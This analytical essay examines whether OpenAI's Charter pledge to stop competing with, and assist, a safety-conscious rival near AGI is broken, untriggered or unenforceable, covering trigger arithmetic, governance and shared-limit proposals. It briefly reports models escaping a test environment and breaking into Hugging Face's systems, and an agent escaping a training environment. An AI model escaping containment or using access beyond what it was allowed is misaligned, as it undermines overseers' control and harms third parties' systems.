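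Alexander acknowledged an objection to the comparison, that every increase in temperature does some harm while a weak chatbot may do none. The critics answered that harmless chatbots still "burn timeline" by bringing dangerous systems closer. Alexander noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which cut the time left for safety research from twenty years to eight. He suspected that they had overreacted.

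If OpenAI's work left safety researchers with twelve fewer years, as those dates suggest at face value, and stepping aside later gave the leading lab two extra years, each late year would have to be worth six early ones to make up for the loss. That is possible, because researchers can learn more from systems that resemble AGI than from chatbots. Alexander guessed that OpenAI reasoned in roughly this way, and believed a careful lab with a two-year lead should keep it until just before dangerous systems appear and use it then.

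Alexander was sceptical because such leads had not lasted. Within months of OpenAI's language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. The plan also depended on companies behaving best when they had the most to gain from behaving badly. OpenAI said it wanted society to adapt to each system before the next, so Alexander thought it should wait between releases. Instead, it had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

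OpenAI had cited the pledge in its statement as one way it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Alexander called the pledge "a great start" but asked who would decide what counted as AGI, which projects were value-aligned, and whether one had a better-than-even chance. He wanted OpenAI to publish firmer plans in advance so that nobody could change the criteria later, and compared this to ExxonMobil binding itself to change course at exactly 1.5 degrees of warming. He set himself a reminder for March 2024 to check whether anything had come of it. Two and a half years after that date, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had campaigned to keep OpenAI under its non-profit's control, was still asking what the company had done to prepare to carry out the pledge.

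### Had a rival met the trigger?

An essay from March 2026 argued that OpenAI's Charter now obliged it to stop competing and help a rival lab. It cited Altman's forecasts to argue that AGI was probably less than two years away, and rankings of current models to argue that the other lab was ahead.

This is a fair challenge to a company whose chief executive makes such forecasts, but the argument is missing a step. The trigger concerns one particular project, and a forecast that somebody will build AGI soon doesn't establish which project will do it. A ranking shows whose released models are better this month, which is only weak evidence of who will reach AGI first.

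Suppose that AGI is 70 per cent likely within two years, and that three labs, one of them OpenAI, are equally likely to build it first. Each lab's chance of being first within that time is a third of 70 per cent, or about 23 per cent. Even if AGI were certain to arrive, each would have only a 33 per cent chance. If AGI is 70 per cent likely, one rival's chance would pass 50 per cent only if it held more than five-sevenths of that 70 per cent, or about 71 per cent of it. A rival could rank first among the labs without having such a commanding lead.

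The result changes if "success" means building AGI within two years at all, whether or not another lab does it sooner. Several labs can then pass 50 per cent together. Whether they do depends on how far they tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons. In every row below, the chance that at least one of the three labs builds AGI within two years is about 70 per cent:

| Meaning of "success" | Assumption about the three labs | Each lab's chance | Rivals above 50%? |
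|---|---|---|---|
| Building AGI first | All equally likely to be first | 23% | None |
| Building AGI at all | Their chances are independent | 33% | None |
| Building AGI at all | 71% chance that current methods are good enough; if so, each lab independently has an 80% chance | 57% | Both |
| Building AGI at all | All succeed or all fail | 70% | Both |

If the three labs' chances are independent, the 70 per cent forecast gives each lab a 33 per cent chance of success, because AGI fails to arrive only if all three fail, and 0.67³ is about 0.3. Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. The leading labs build similar systems, so if current methods are good enough for one of them, they are probably good enough for the others. On this meaning of "success", someone who accepts the 70 per cent forecast could reasonably say that the example trigger has been met.

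OpenAI could still reply that it promised to yield to a project that comes close "before we do", and in this example its rivals are no closer than it is. The pledge also refers to a single project. If two rivals qualified, OpenAI would have to choose one, and lending its researchers to that lab might make the other hurry. So the March argument depends on showing that a particular rival was clearly ahead on the way to AGI, and on reading "success" in the way less convenient for OpenAI.

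By September 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and its leaders had openly invoked the arrival of AGI at the release, according to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If OpenAI has built AGI by the Charter's definition, no rival can now come close to building it "before we do", unless one had already done so. A company that decides for itself when it has reached AGI can therefore decide when the pledge stops applying. OpenAI has also more recently described AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, which leaves no obvious date from which to count back two years.

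### Who would certify a rival

If a rival passed 50 per cent, someone would have to decide whether it was value-aligned and safety-conscious. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since former OpenAI staff founded it and it often talks about catastrophic risk. But in August 2026 Altman warned against a few powerful companies controlling AI. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* took his remarks to be about Anthropic's Dario Amodei. If Altman believes that Anthropic would concentrate power, he could cite the Charter as grounds for refusing to help it.

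*The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) argued that the labs race mainly because they fear one another, and that each chief executive considers himself "the safe pair of hands". An executive who believes that will find it hard to certify another lab as safe.

Safety is no easier to judge. In September, Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe. According to Curi and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

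A sensible test of whether a project is "safety-conscious" is whether the world would be safer if OpenAI helped it than if OpenAI kept competing with it. If the term meant having solved these problems, no project would qualify, and the pledge would be useless because OpenAI wrote it for a time when developers would still need to work on safety. A rival with serious faults could pass the comparative test, and the answer would also have to account for OpenAI's own faults. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

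The companies could at least collect evidence about one another. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies came close to an agreement to test each other's models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with both companies on safety concerns that September. Joint testing would show how a rival's models behave under pressure, but not what the rival's managers would do with AGI, which is most of what "value-aligned" seems to mean.

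Within OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee would most likely judge whether the promise applies. It is a committee of the non-profit's board whose only duty is to the mission. It has some power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified during Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's authority covers "safety and security", and OpenAI has not explained how it interprets that phrase. Yielding to a rival could count as a major safety decision or as a business decision outside the committee's authority.

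In September 2026 the non-profit appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He is a safety researcher whose earlier departure from OpenAI had troubled one observer. According to the critical review *OpenAI Report Card*, he and Kolter are the only ones of the non-profit's eleven directors who do not also sit on the company's board. The other nine would have to decide whether a company they also direct should give up its main business.

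### The April 2026 principles did not delete the pledge

On 26 April 2026, Altman published five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to stop competing is not among them. The nearest equivalent is under resilience, where Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure they had sufficiently solved serious safety or social problems "before proceeding further with our work".

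Altman's statement covers more situations than the pledge does. It could apply when OpenAI is in the lead or when several labs are level, and it does not require OpenAI to certify its partners as value-aligned. It also allows for a pause by the leader, which Bostrom's argument called for and the pledge left out. But Altman described an expectation, not a commitment, and did not say what would trigger it. He also did not say that OpenAI would stop competing with anyone, and two companies can work together on a safety problem and resume racing as soon as they think they have solved it.

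Several outlets reported that OpenAI had withdrawn the pledge. Desmarais, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, wrote in a section heading that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* said the cooperation clause was gone, and Index.vn called the new text a 180-degree shift on competition. The blog post *Their principles* also treated the April document as a new version of the Charter, and criticized OpenAI for reducing AGI, once its reason for existing, to a footnote. The 2018 text mentions AGI twelve times and the 2026 text twice.

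These writers were right that the pledge is missing from the April principles, but wrong to conclude that OpenAI had deleted it. The principles are a separate document, and on 24 June 2026, two months after Altman published them, OpenAI still had the full Charter on its website, including the pledge, and still introduced it as the principles "we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". One of the two remaining mentions of AGI in the April text is in the sentence about collaborating with other AGI efforts, so the count of AGI mentions exaggerates how far OpenAI had dropped the idea.

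The critics' suspicion was still reasonable. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the five new principles guided its work. Those principles do not include the pledge to stop competing, so citing them rather than the Charter gave outsiders grounds to wonder whether OpenAI still meant what the Charter said. Altman had promised in April to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not mention the Charter in that statement or explain how the two texts fit together.

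The pledge also gained some legal backing in the autumn of 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to Not For Private Gain, their agreements with OpenAI require the new corporation to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. In September 2026 the group asked OpenAI to confirm, in its first annual report on that mission, that it was still committed to stop competing and start assisting, and to describe how it was preparing to do so. As of early December, OpenAI is not known to have publicly confirmed or renounced the pledge.

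### Broken, untriggered or unenforceable

To show that OpenAI has broken the pledge, a critic would have to name a project that met the pledge's conditions while OpenAI kept competing with it. Nobody has done so convincingly. Anthropic in 2026 is the most plausible example, but it requires a generous reading of "success", evidence that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, and a judgement that Anthropic was value-aligned. Reasonable people could reject any of these. Leaving the pledge out of a new document does not break it, although it may be a sign that OpenAI is less likely to keep it.

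The evidence better fits a promise that has not been triggered. That is a weaker defence than it sounds, because OpenAI wrote the conditions and has never said how it would apply them. A company can also be at fault for failing to prepare before a promise falls due. To hand over researchers and computing power to a competitor, OpenAI would need at least a way to judge rivals' progress and some idea of what its investors and staff would accept. If it began working these out only after a rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, it would use up part of that time.

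The pledge could also be unenforceable, even if a rival clearly met its conditions. The attorneys general are in the best position to press OpenAI, since they negotiated the agreements that refer to the Charter. But the Charter leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", and a requirement to adopt it does not obviously stop OpenAI from revising it later. Musk's lawsuit offers little guidance, because by KTVU's account it was about OpenAI's turn to profit. Without a court to rely on, outsiders can only apply the public pressure that Andrew Critch had valued in the Charter, which works poorly when OpenAI can say that no rival has qualified.

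### Shared limits in place of stepping aside

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that commercial competition speeds up progress, offers people more choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". In its 2018 Charter, by contrast, OpenAI had named a competitive race late in the development of AGI as a danger. The two positions are compatible, because rivalry among products can be healthy even if a rush to build superintelligence is not.

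Altman and Brockman also propose a remedy for the rush in the statement. They want leading labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to loosen those limits as safety methods improve. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI considers shared rules necessary to keep cautious labs from being left behind. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. It also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, "at a real competitive cost".

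OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared gauge of progress. Jack Clark had told Congress in 2018 that the field had poor tools for measuring how far AI had advanced, and a shared gauge could help with that. If every lab published comparable scores, outsiders could see when one was pulling ahead, though they could not work out from the scores that lab's chance of building AGI within two years.

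The proposal otherwise has much the same gaps as the pledge. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to one that didn't. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, thought it absurd for the head of one of the largest labs to complain about the speed of AI: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." On the same day, Anthropic announced that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Six weeks is short, but Anthropic did not make the delay depend on an agreement with its rivals.

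The best defence of moving away from the pledge is that the pledge suits a race between two projects better than a race among several. If OpenAI withdrew in 2026, the remaining labs would still be competing, and the leader might still not dare to pause. If OpenAI also lent the leader its staff and computers, the lead might grow enough to allow a pause, but one company would then have far more power than any other. OpenAI has argued that the safer future is one in which power is "broadly distributed". According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told employees in October about three proposals for developing AI safely, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. Anyone who fears that outcome has a reason not to strengthen the leader. Limits that apply to every lab would avoid this problem and could take effect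 well before anyone was two years from AGI.

The weakness of this defence is that shared limits require many parties to agree. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for global standards in September, but that month the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause because China would not. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A company gives up little by supporting limits that it expects nobody to adopt. OpenAI could keep the stop-and-assist pledge, by contrast, with the cooperation of only the rival it chose to assist.

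OpenAI could also campaign for shared limits and still promise to step aside if they failed and a responsible rival came close to AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman as once saying of AGI that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If that is still the company's view, it would give up little by confirming the pledge as long as no rival qualifies.
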